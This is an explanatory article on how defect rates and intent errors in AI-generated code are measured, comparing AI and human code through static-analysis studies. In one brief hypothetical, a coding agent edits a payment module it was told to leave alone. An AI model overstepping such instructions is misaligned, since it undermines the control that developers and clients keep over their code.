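# Does AI-generated code change the bug rate and the intent errors of software delivered to clients?

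## What is a software defect, and how is a defect rate measured?

A software defect, or bug, is a flaw in a program that can make it behave incorrectly. A defect rate is the number of defects divided by the amount of code, the number of changes, or the time that has passed. Software suppliers have long tracked defect rates because defects cost more to repair the later they are found. Now that artificial intelligence writes much of the code they deliver, suppliers and their clients want to know whether the rate has gone up or down. Studies disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted, when they counted it, and what they divided it by.

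The *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*, published by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) and widely used in the industry, defines a defect as an imperfection in a work product that leaves it short of its requirements or specifications. It defines a failure as an event in which the system does not perform a required function within set limits. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls the flaw a "fault". It adds that some defects never cause a failure, and that engineers cannot always trace a failure to a single defect, because several different changes to the code might each prevent it. The number of defects in a program therefore depends partly on the counting convention.

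### One feature, from request to use

In an invented example, a chain of clinics asks its software supplier to text patients a reminder the day before each appointment. An analyst at the supplier turns the request into a specification, a written statement of what the software must do: at 9 a.m. on the day before an appointment, send the patient a text message. Reviewers can start counting defects at this stage, before any code exists, by looking for requirements that are missing or contradict each other. Suppose they overlook that the clinics close at weekends and that the client wanted Monday's patients reminded on Friday, while the front desk could still fill a cancelled slot. Code that follows this specification exactly will contain a bug of intent, meaning that it does what its author intended but not what the client wanted.

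A developer now writes the code, and finds "the day before" by subtracting one from the day of the month. This works for the 2nd to the 31st. For an appointment on the 1st, it gives day 0, which matches no date, so the patient gets no message. This is a logic bug, because the code doesn't do what its author meant. The supplier can already check the file with static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it. The tool compares the program's text with a list of rules and prints a warning wherever a rule matches. No common rule covers a mistaken idea about calendars, so the tool may well print no warning about the reminder code.

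The next step is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outcomes with the expected ones. Developers usually test small pieces alone, then the pieces together, then the whole system, and they can count the failed tests at each level. But they often lose these counts, and the IEEE Computer Society warns that data on defects may disappear unless someone records them. According to its guide, running every possible case could take months even for a simple program, so testers always work with a sample. The tests will miss a defect that affects only appointments on the 1st if the sample includes no such appointment.

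The developer then submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase. A colleague reads and comments on it, may ask for revisions, and then either rejects it or merges it into the codebase. Researchers can also count these comments and requests for revision. Sites that host code keep a record of every merged change and any later changes to the same lines, so researchers outside the project can search for follow-up fixes, which are changes that repair a fault introduced by an earlier merge.

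Before the client takes over the software, it goes through acceptance tests, which are agreed with the client and check that the software does what the client ordered. End users generally run these tests or take part in them. A receptionist might try the reminders on a Tuesday, see that Wednesday's patients get their texts, and approve the software. Both bugs are then escaped defects, meaning defects still present when the software reaches the client. The Monday problem appears on the first weekend. The other bug can go weeks without causing a failure. If the supplier delivers on the 3rd, nothing goes wrong until the end of the month, and not even then if the 1st falls on a Sunday. After delivery, the things that can be counted are failures, outages and complaints.

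The analyser and testing would therefore find neither of these two defects, and review might well miss both, but a few months of use would reveal them. A defect count taken just after the code is written measures the work of whoever wrote it, while a count taken after acceptance also depends on how well the testers, reviewers and client caught defects. If AI made raw code worse and reviewers caught all the extra defects, the early count would rise while the late one stayed flat, and two accurate studies of the same supplier would report different results.

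### What AI writes

AI can be used at several points on this path, and to very different degrees. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of AI traces in more than 180 million code repositories, describes a range from autocompletion to pull requests that a machine produces on its own. With autocompletion, a tool proposes the rest of a line and the developer accepts it with a keystroke. With more help, the developer describes a function in ordinary words and edits the draft that the tool returns. A coding agent, at the far end of the range, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little supervision. Given the clinics' specification, an agent could write the reminder code and its tests, run them, and open the pull request before any person had looked at the code. "AI-assisted code" covers this whole range, which is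 one reason to ask what kind of help the programmers in any study had.

In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, respondents attributed on average about 47% of their recent code wholly to agents, 38% to themselves with AI help and 27% to themselves alone. These averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges. Some AI companies give higher shares for their own code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90% of its own code.

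Measuring a separate defect rate for AI-assisted code requires knowing which code that is, and public records are an unreliable way to identify it. Khosravani and Mockus searched data from October 2025 for commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found 28,154 under the agent's own account. When they added commits under developers' own names that had the agent's signature in the description, the total rose to 850,157, which they treat as a lower bound. Claude Code was the largest agent among commits but hardly appeared among pull requests, where OpenAI's Codex was the largest. Codex, in turn, hardly appeared among commits. Agents found through pull requests mostly seemed to build features, while those found through commits mostly seemed to do maintenance, so a study's mix of tools and tasks depends on which of the two it samples. The study may also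 count the AI code it misses as human-written, which would tend to shrink any difference it measures between the two groups.

### What to divide by

The classic defect rate is defect density, the number of defects found divided by the size of the software, usually in thousands of lines of code. Because it counts only the defects found, a team that tests harder finds more and looks worse. Lines are easy to count, but the same behaviour can take forty lines or a hundred, depending on who or what writes it.

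A rate per pull request suits research on public repositories, where every pull request leaves a dated record. However, pull requests have no fixed size. One may correct a single character or replace half a program, and a developer can split the same job into two pull requests or ten. A rate per feature is closest to what a client orders and pays for, though features also vary in size and somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. A support desk can use a rate per month to predict its workload, but that rate also rises when a team simply delivers more.

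These rates can give opposite results. Suppose two teams build the same ten features (the numbers here are invented). One team writes its code by hand, while the other uses AI, finishes in half the time and produces twice as much code. Both then search for defects with equal care.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 10 |
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Pull requests | 20 | 40 |
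| Months of work | 4 | 2 |
| Defects found | 20 | 30 |
| Defects per thousand lines | 4 | 3 |
| Defects per pull request | 1 | 0.75 |
| Defects per feature | 2 | 3 |
| Defects per month of work | 5 | 15 |

Per line, the AI team's code is a quarter better. Per feature it is half as bad again, and per month of work three times as bad, with the very same thirty defects in the numerator each time. The arithmetic behind the reversal is short:

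defects per feature = defects per thousand lines × thousands of lines per feature

Multiplying defect density by code length gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 defects per feature for hand-written code and 3 × 1 = 3 for AI-generated code. At these densities, AI-generated code has more defects per feature whenever it is more than a third longer than the hand-written version. In this example, a client who orders ten features receives 30 defects with AI instead of 20, even though the defect density is lower.

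Whether AI code is longer than human code depends on the tool and the task. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 functions (small named units of a program) from open-source projects with versions that three AI models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The AI versions were on average about seven lines shorter. Shorter code can look worse per line even when it has fewer defects per function. Those models were older and wrote isolated functions, so the result is weak evidence of how long the code is when today's agents build a whole feature.

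The number of changes per finished feature can also vary. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Their results do not include a defect rate, but they suggest that a firm could start producing many more changes per delivered feature. Its defects per change could then fall while its defects per feature stayed the same.

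### Warnings, fixes, outages and complaints

The numerator is at least as problematic. Researchers have used four different proxies for defects, of which static analyser warnings are the easiest to collect. A warning means that code matches a pattern somebody considered risky. After removing style rules, Cotroneo and colleagues counted 429,247 warnings in the human-written Python functions. About 47% came from one rule against accessing parts of a program that are private by convention, which open-source programmers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human total drops to about 227,000, much closer to the 185,110 for the ChatGPT versions.

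In the same data, DeepSeek-Coder, another of the three models, ranks ahead of the human programmers in Python if one counts warnings, but behind them if one counts functions with at least one warning. Its code drew 319,643 warnings in all, fewer than the humans' code, but 173,899 of its 285,249 functions had at least one, compared with 158,221 for the humans. The model also returned nothing for 19,612 of the functions, and an analyser can find very little to flag in an empty answer.

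A follow-up fix is better evidence that something was wrong, because a person thought it worth repairing. For the same reason, the number of fixes depends on how closely people look and how much time they have, so a neglected program gets few fixes. It is also not always clear which changes count as fixes. When the supplier moves Monday's reminders to Friday, it may record the change as a new feature.

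An outage is a failure severe enough that users lose the service. The number of outages a firm has depends on where its defects are and how well the rest of the system handles them. A broken machine or a power cut can also cause an outage, even if the new code has no defects. A failure leads to a complaint only if somebody notices it, blames the software, and writes to report it.

Three flaws in the reminder code would leave different traces. An unused variable draws a warning but has no other effect. A call to the text-message company with no time limit on the reply may also draw a warning, since the analyser in the Python study has a rule for missing time limits. If nobody acts on the warning and the company's system hangs, the clinics' booking system may hang too, and the supplier will have an outage, many complaints and, by evening, a fix. The mistake about the 1st of the month draws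 no warning and causes no outage. It may not bring a complaint either, because a patient who never gets a text can't know that one was due.

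## How does a logic bug differ from a bug of intent?

A logic bug occurs when the code doesn't do what its author meant, while a bug of intent occurs when the code does what its author meant but the author misunderstood what the client wanted. The clinics' reminder software had one of each. The missing texts for appointments on the 1st were a logic bug, and the Sunday reminders for Monday's patients were a bug of intent.

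Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to give 10% off every order over 100 euros before tax, and tax adds 20%. The developer assumes that "over 100 euros" refers to the amount the customer pays, and writes code that tests the total after tax. An order of 90 euros comes to 108 euros with tax, so the customer gets a discount the owner never meant to give. This is a bug of intent because the code works as the developer meant.

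The code grants the discount when 1.2 × the price before tax is more than 100, which happens whenever that price is above 83.33 euros. Orders from 83.34 to 100 euros before tax therefore get the discount by mistake, while all other orders are handled correctly. If the owner tests the shop with one order of 50 euros and another of 200, both will look right.

Now suppose the developer understood the owner and tests the price before tax, but multiplies it by 0.1 instead of 0.9 to take off the 10%. An order of 200 euros should cost 180 euros before tax, and the code charges 20. This is a logic bug, which the developer would recognise on seeing the bill, without asking the owner. The same developer could study the 108-euro order and find no fault with it.

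| Did the author understand what the client wanted? | Does the code do what the author meant? | Result | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct code | Tests the price before tax, takes off 10% |
| Yes | No | Logic bug | Tests the price before tax, takes off 90% |
| No | Yes | Bug of intent | Tests the total after tax, takes off 10% |
| No | No | Usually both | Tests the total after tax, takes off 90% |

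The last row includes "usually" because two errors can cancel out. A developer who wrongly believes that the owner means the total after tax might also pick the wrong variable and accidentally test the price before tax. The shop then works as the owner wants until a colleague reads the developer's notes and changes the code to match them.

The same line of code can belong in either of the middle rows. If the developer thought the owner meant the total after tax, a line that tests the after-tax total is a bug of intent. If the developer understood the owner correctly but picked the wrong variable, the same line is a logic bug. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what the developer meant, such as a specification, a comment or a message to a colleague. "Meant" here refers to the behaviour the developer wanted the code to produce. The clinics' developer intended to subtract one from the day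 of the month, and the code did so, but what matters is the result that the subtraction was supposed to produce.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction between validation and verification. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook, credits the best-known wording to Barry Boehm, who wrote *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). In that wording, validation answers the question "am I building the right product?" and verification answers "am I building the product right?" The textbook explains validation as understanding what the customer intends, and verification as satisfying it. According to a 1993 US National Academies report on the Space Shuttle's software, verification shows that the software matches its specification, and validation shows that the system meets its operational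 goals.

If the shop's specification says "total including tax", the discount code passes verification and fails validation. But these checks don't match the two kinds of bug exactly, because verification compares code with the specification, not with what the developer meant. If the specification correctly says "before tax" and the developer misreads it, the code does what the developer meant, so it has a bug of intent. It still fails verification, and anyone with the specification can find the problem. Checking the code against the specification doesn't help when the misunderstanding is already in the specification.

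In *Software Engineering* (1979), Boehm had already argued that engineers who turn an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program are not meeting their full responsibility, because they must also help work out suitable specifications. In one of his examples, a team building an order-processing system did exemplary top-down programming but put too little effort into deciding what the system should do. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual process it replaced.

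### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error draw a related distinction. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, such as a person putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Norman defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, which excludes errors in choosing goals. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason first asks whether the actions went as planned. If not, the error was a slip or a lapse of memory. If they did but failed to bring about the desired outcome, it was probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate. For example, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

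Logic bugs include slips of the keyboard and bad reasoning about how to reach a goal that the author has understood, whereas a bug of intent comes from having the wrong goal. A mistake in Reason's sense is therefore not always a bug of intent. The doctor with the wrong formula and the clinics' developer with the faulty plan for finding the previous day both made mistakes, but both understood what they were trying to achieve. In software, a mistake of that kind results in a logic bug.

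Norman's account of how people notice slips applies well to bugs. To notice a slip, a person must be able to compare what they expected with what happened, and the difference must be visible. One person in Norman's collection poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and noticed only when about to pour the coffee. With a logic bug, the code's author can make this comparison and may eventually see the difference. With a bug of intent, the code does what its author expects, so the comparison has to start from what the client expects.

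Medicine has also used both a narrow and a broad definition of "error". According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a survey of definitions in the medical literature, James Reason originally used the word only for the failure to complete a planned action as intended. The US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err is Human* then applied it to wrong plans as well. Error counts based on these two definitions can't be compared. Bug counts in software have the same problem, because one team may record unmet wishes as bugs while another records only broken code.

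### The intent gap

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Microsoft researcher Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical AI model writes code for the first reading. That code runs without errors and looks right, but it has a bug of intent if the user wanted the second.

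Lahiri defines the gap as any difference between what the user means and what the program does, so it covers more than bugs of intent. A wrong multiplication in a correctly understood discount would also fall into it. The duplicates example concerns only the part of the gap that arises before coding starts.

Lahiri argues that the gap is as old as software engineering and that AI widens it in two ways. AI produces code faster than people can review it, which fits Chen and Stratton's finding that review became the bottleneck in firms using agents. AI-generated code also tends to look right whether or not it is, so its errors are harder to spot. Lahiri adds that human developers settle an ambiguity through conversation and knowledge of the client's business, while language models rely on patterns in their training data. This contrast is somewhat too neat, because a hurried developer may also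 take the usual reading without asking, and a team can tell an agent to ask questions before it starts. Lahiri makes the case for a research programme and does not measure how much AI has widened the gap.

Its most consequential claim is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In testing, an oracle is the source of the right answer against which a result is checked. The specification can serve as the oracle for code, but the specification itself can only be checked against what the user wants, and no document is certain to contain that. For example, the words "remove duplicates" don't show which of the two lists this particular user needs.

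Some bad specifications can be caught without consulting a user, as one of Lahiri's own examples shows. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". It described a program that finds the elements two lists share, and it required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always meets both conditions, so a program that never found anything would have passed. An automated check against sample inputs and outputs exposed the flaw, though the samples had to come from somebody who knew what the program was for. The claim is strongest where two readings are both sensible, as with the shop's discount, because then the only way to learn which was meant is to ask.

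"The user" may also be more than one person. In the 1979 paper, Boehm blamed misunderstandings among users, buyers, developers, testers and trainers on specifications written in ordinary prose. The shop's accountant might want the threshold to apply before tax, while the marketing manager has already advertised it with tax included. The client then has to decide what it wants before anyone can judge whether the developer understood it.

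### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a developer explicitly tells a coding agent to test the price before tax, and the agent's code tests the total after tax. This is an instruction violation. Whether it is also a logic bug or a bug of intent depends on what the agent set out to do. If its written plan was to "check the total including tax", the agent seems to have misread the instruction before writing the code, which suggests a bug of intent. If the plan was to use the price before tax, the code failed to follow it, which suggests a logic bug. Often there is no plan, or no guarantee that the plan reflects how the model arrived at the code.

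*IntentCoding* (2026) examines such a case. The researchers asked DeepSeek-Coder for code that involved an even number, and the model wrote a loop that started at 1 instead of 2. They then compared the model's scores for the next symbol with the request visible and with it masked. Making the request visible raised the score of the correct symbol, "2", from 0.242 to 0.359, which was not enough for the model to choose it. It is hard to say whether the model "understood" the request. DeepSeek-Coder is also an old model by now, so the example is better evidence that a request can influence the output too weakly than of how current agents behave.

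Calling the result an instruction violation avoids the difficulty, because we can judge that from the instruction and the work alone. But an instruction violation is not always a defect. If the developer tells an agent to leave the payment module alone and the agent tidies the code without changing what it does, the agent has violated the instruction but the shop still works.

When users leave a wish unstated, there is no instruction to compare the code with. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of the ways AI tools handle what their users want, describes two such cases. In one, users leave something open, deliberately or without thinking about it, as when they ask for a sound to be added to an audio scene and don't mention its volume. In the other, they know what they want but can't put it into words. For example, a parent may recognise a toddler "getting into mischief" at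 a glance but be unable to list the criteria a camera would need to detect it.

Not every gap of this kind leads to a bug. The shop's owner never said whether the discount line on the receipt should appear above or below the tax, and may not care. A workable test is whether the client would have objected if shown the behaviour before it caused any trouble. A developer's 2026 article for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes a web service that fails this test. Its code is tidy and its database queries are safe, but any logged-in user can delete any other user's data, because nobody wrote down that only administrators may delete things. The client may never have thought about deletion rights, but would certainly object. Unwanted extras can also fail the test. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* lists extraneous requirements, along with missing and wrong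 ones, as errors that arise when developers don't know what the customer wants.

Clients also change their minds, so code has to be judged against what the client wanted on a particular date. If, a month after delivery, the owner raises the threshold to 150 euros, the old code has no defect and the owner is ordering a change. If the owner announced the new threshold before delivery and the message never reached the developer, the delivered code has a bug of intent. Such changes are normal. Boehm's 1979 paper reports that at one IBM software organisation, on average 25% of a project's requirements changed during development, even though IBM set those requirements itself. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), Boehm attributed such changes partly to new regulations and other outside events, and partly to people coming to understand the job better as they worked. The second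 cause makes bugs of intent hard to count, because an owner who sees the finished shop and says "that isn't what I wanted" may be expressing an old wish for the first time or a new one, and may not know which.

The last hard case is a supplier who met the written contract but not the need. Suppose the owner signed a specification that reads "over 100 euros including tax" without noticing the last two words, and the code matches it. The software has a bug of intent because the owner wanted something else, and on Boehm's view of the engineer's duties the supplier should have asked. But the supplier can fairly reply that the owner had every chance to read the specification. If any later disappointment counted as a defect, a supplier's defect rate would depend on how well its clients knew their own business. It makes sense to record departures from the contract separately from departures from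 the need, since the contract may determine who pays for the repair but doesn't make the software any more useful.

Sometimes even the contract is ambiguous. In a 1983 paper, Boehm warns of requirements that look definite but allow conflicting interpretations, which people discover only much later. One example is a promise of "real-time response to status queries", which a supplier could claim to have kept with almost any delay. Boehm's testable version allows 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third.

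### From client to developer to AI

A developer who writes code by hand implements their own understanding of what the client wants, which may already miss some of the client's meaning. If the developer uses AI, they must also put that understanding into words, which can lose more of the meaning.

The shop's owner might tell the developer "10% off orders over 100 euros", meaning the total before tax. If the developer takes this to mean the total after tax and asks the AI for that, the owner's meaning is lost between client and developer. The AI's code will match the request, so the developer will approve it. Alternatively, the developer may understand the owner but type only "10% off orders over 100 euros" and get code that tests the total after tax, in which case the meaning is lost between developer and AI. The developer knows what the owner wants and can catch this error, but only by reading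 the code closely enough to see which total it uses.

The second loss resembles what Norman called a description error, in which a person's intention is right but its description is too loose to single out one object. Someone put the sugar-bowl lid on the coffee cup because both had openings of the same size. Likewise, "order total" fits two different numbers in the shop's database. A developer working by hand can also pick the wrong number, but that mistake is a logic bug. AI may therefore turn some of what would have been logic bugs into misunderstandings, even where the total number of bugs stays the same.

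Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer understands 95% of the details that matter to the client, and that the AI's code reflects 95% of what the developer had in mind. If the two kinds of error are independent, the code gets about 90% of the details right (0.95 × 0.95), so the share that goes wrong nearly doubles, from 5% to about 10%. Whether hand-written code would do better depends on how many details the developer would have got wrong while coding, and on how many of the AI's errors the developer catches.

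Speed adds a further risk, because an agent that can produce code in minutes makes it much easier to order work to start before finding out what the customer wants. Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, tells students about a boss who gives programmers that order. Many of the students have worked in industry, and some have received it. Even among those who thought the head start had worked, nobody has ever told Berry that their team avoided changing any code. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence. An early version can also help by letting the client see a misunderstanding sooner, and Boehm recommended quick prototypes in 1983 for that reason.

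Clients who use AI themselves work without a developer. This removes one opportunity for misunderstanding, but it also removes the person most likely to ask clarifying questions such as "before or after tax?" In the O'Reilly article, an experienced developer acting as their own client had Claude Code build an app to say when to leave home for the bus. The app was running in about two minutes and predicted the wait accurately, but for a bus going in the opposite direction. The developer had not specified the direction, and the AI had chosen the wrong stop's ID number.

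## Does newly written AI code contain more defects than human code?

Most large comparisons of AI-generated and human-written code count the warnings that a static analyser prints. Such a tool would miss the bug in the bus app, because recognising it required knowing which way the developer was travelling. Neither kind of code has consistently fewer warnings. Functions by older AI models often had fewer warnings than the human versions, but usually more per line. On a set of difficult tasks, code from a model released in May 2026 had about as many warnings as human code, but more of its functions had possible security flaws.

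### Matched functions

Cotroneo and colleagues compared 507,044 human functions in Python and Java with AI versions of the same functions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reuses those functions and adds 280,518 in C, for a total of 787,562. Because both studies use the same Python and Java data, the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

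Each human function had a docstring, a short note describing what the function does. Each model received the docstring and the function's signature (its name and inputs) and wrote the rest. For each programming language, the researchers ran the same static analyser on every version, with the rules about style and documentation switched off. The humans and models all wrote the same functions, so no model could look worse merely because its tasks were harder.

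In the table below, "OpenAI" refers to GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. The figures per thousand lines are rough estimates, calculated from each author's total warnings and average function length.

| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
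| C functions with a warning | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python warnings per 1,000 lines | 120 | 95 | 200 | 280 |
| Java warnings per 1,000 lines | 65 | 80 | 145 | 80 |
| C warnings per 1,000 lines | 30 | 45 | 140 | 70 |

Counted by function, the models had lower defect rates than the humans in three of the nine comparisons and about the same rates in two more. Counted by line, the humans had lower rates in every comparison except the one with GPT-3.5's Python. That exception disappears if the rule against accessing private parts of a program is left out, since the human rate then falls to about 60 per thousand lines and GPT-3.5's to about 90.

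The two counts differ because the AI functions were about half as long. They averaged 6.6 lines against 12.8 for the human functions in Python, 7.8 against 14.1 in Java, and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Since all versions of a function share the same description, the rate per function is closer to a rate per feature, but only if the versions do the same work. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They didn't test this, but if they are right, some of the models' counts are low because their code does less.

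Averages across the models hide large differences between them. DeepSeek-Coder alone accounts for Cotroneo and colleagues' conclusion that AI models are "much worse with Java code", which they based on the models having, on average, about 22,000 more flagged functions than the humans. GPT-3.5 had about 2,200 more flagged Java functions than the humans and Qwen2.5-Coder had about 15,700 fewer, so without DeepSeek-Coder the AI average would be below the human figure. The 2026 paper makes a similar slip when it describes the volume of AI defects as substantially higher in Python and Java, because in its own totals, two of the three models drew fewer warnings than the humans in each language.

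Many of the warnings also have little to do with whether the code works. In Java, the most common warning in the human code was for functions with too many branches, which are hard to read and test but may be correct. The models' typical fault was to accept an input and never use it. In C, this happened 17,435 times in the human code and 87,606 times in DeepSeek-Coder's. Another C rule flags two neighbouring inputs of the same type, because a programmer could easily swap them by accident. This rule produced over half of the warnings in a category that made up 34% to 48% of each author's total. But the models were given the list of inputs, so these warnings largely reflect the original programmer's choice.

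The comparison probably also favours the humans because their functions came from established projects, where colleagues may have reviewed and repaired them for years, while the AI versions were first attempts. The models wrote each Python or Java function from a description of about 25 words, without access to the rest of the project and without running any tests. Coding agents can now read the project and run tests. But some of the original functions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the AI versions look more like the human ones.

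### A newer model on difficult tasks

To check whether newer models had the same problems, Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They first collected 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the older models had each drawn three or more warnings, with at least one type of flaw in common. Claude then attempted 600 of these tasks once each, 200 per language.

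| Share of functions with | Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defect warning | Human | 62.0% | 57.5% | 72.0% |
| A defect warning | Claude | 63.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| A security warning | Human | 15.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| A security warning | Claude | 28.0% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| A high-severity security warning | Human | 1.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| A high-severity security warning | Claude | 7.5% | 2.5% | 14.0% |

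Claude's code drew 933 defect warnings and the human code drew 947. The difference in length had also mostly disappeared, with Claude's functions 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The half-length functions were therefore specific to particular older models, and an estimate of AI defect density based on them is out of date.

The choice of tasks should, if anything, put Claude at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked tasks that other AI models had failed on, not ones that humans had. Near-equality on such tasks is a fairly good result. But it doesn't give a defect rate for ordinary work, and like the larger comparison, it concerns isolated functions.

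### Security flaws

A security flaw is a defect that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take control of a machine. To find these, the researchers used another analyser, Semgrep, which searches for known risky patterns. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions, 8.0% of those by GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, and 5.7% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder. The gap was widest in Java, where it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the models' functions. In C, it flagged 8.9% of the human functions, which was within the models' range of 6.7% to 9.4%.

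The human and AI authors also tended to make different errors. Semgrep found 13,419 possible command injections in GPT-3.5's Python and 2,243 in the human code. In a command injection, an attacker hides an operating-system command in text that the program passes on. Human C code had the most high-severity findings, 13,565 against 5,941 for gpt-oss. Most of the excess came from buffer overflows, where a program writes past the memory set aside for it. But the human C functions were much longer. Per line, gpt-oss did only slightly better than the humans, Qwen2.5-Coder about the same and DeepSeek-Coder about three times worse.

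On the 600 difficult tasks, 30.2% of Claude's functions had a security warning, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Command injection, a known weakness of older and much weaker models, was again among the causes, with 26 findings in Claude's Python and 8 in the human code.

The size of the gap is less certain. Just over half of the 600 tasks were chosen at least partly because older models had introduced the same security weakness when doing them, so the sample leaned towards work that AI models tend to do insecurely. The human rate of 22.7% is also far above the 3% to 9% found across all functions, which confirms that these tasks are unusual. Not every warning is a real opening for an attacker, either. A line of code that builds a command from input is dangerous if a stranger can supply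 that input, but may be harmless if only the developer can.

In an early test of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, which Cotroneo and colleagues cite, about 40% of the outputs had vulnerabilities. Pearce and colleagues chose 89 security-sensitive scenarios for the test, so the result doesn't show what share of all AI-generated code is insecure.

### AI changes in real projects

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how well new AI code fits into existing programs, which studies of isolated functions can't show. It covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 public repositories, with each commit explicitly marked by one of five AI tools. The researchers ran analysers on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a new warning only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

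About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The share ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, with Devin, Cursor and Claude in between. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells" (code that works but is hard to maintain), 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real.

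The correctness issues were concentrated in 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total, which averaged more than 17 issues each. Most of the issues involved a name that the program used but never defined. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in a test script for Intel's RealSense cameras but never gave the constant a value, so the script stopped with an error. Static analysis easily finds plain logic bugs of this kind.

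Liu and colleagues did not include a human baseline, because unmarked AI use would make a "human-only" group unreliable and could bias the results. The reason is sound, but without a baseline we can't tell from their figures whether AI commits introduce issues more often than human commits. The rate for human commits in the same repositories might be 5% or 20%.

The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed and added more correctness issues than they removed. Without a human comparison group, these figures don't show whether AI code is worse than human code, because a growing program usually gains flaws along with features, whoever writes it.

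*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), a smaller study, used the same before-and-after method on 1,210 merged bug fixes that coding agents had submitted to Python projects. In 190 of them, or about 16%, the code analyser SonarQube found at least one new issue. SonarQube classed only 48 of the 1,190 issues as bugs, but it gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that gave a function the wrong number of inputs, which can stop a program when it reaches that line.

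Cynthia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the agents in new issues per line changed, although Cursor's median was somewhat higher. The averages per pull request were further apart, at 8.3 new issues for Cursor and 0.5 for OpenAI's Codex. But the sample had only 40 pull requests from Cursor, against 949 from Codex, and one of those 40 accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. The study had no matched human group, and it looked only at merged fixes, which left out whatever reviewers had already rejected.

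### The "1.7 times" figure

For its much-quoted *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for code review, compared AI and human code in 470 open-source pull requests. It counted an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 written with AI and 6.45 in the 150 it took to be human work, a ratio of about 1.7.

Style issues account for only part of the difference. Readability issues were more than three times as common in the AI group, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. But logic and correctness issues were also 75% more common, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common.

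The size of the pull requests might explain the difference CodeRabbit found between AI and human code. The company counted issues per 100 pull requests, regardless of length. If the AI pull requests were on average 1.7 times as long, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line. This is a realistic possibility, since most of the differences among the agents that Cynthia and colleagues studied disappeared after a correction for size. CodeRabbit also reports that pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group, and a few of those can raise an average considerably.

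The developers and their work may also have differed, because nobody assigned developers to use AI or gave both groups the same feature to build. Developers might use AI mainly for large additions to unfamiliar code, or those who use it most might be less experienced. Either would raise the count even if AI hadn't made anyone's code worse. Labeling errors would probably narrow the gap instead, because the company assumed that pull requests without signs of AI use were human and may have missed some AI-assisted code.

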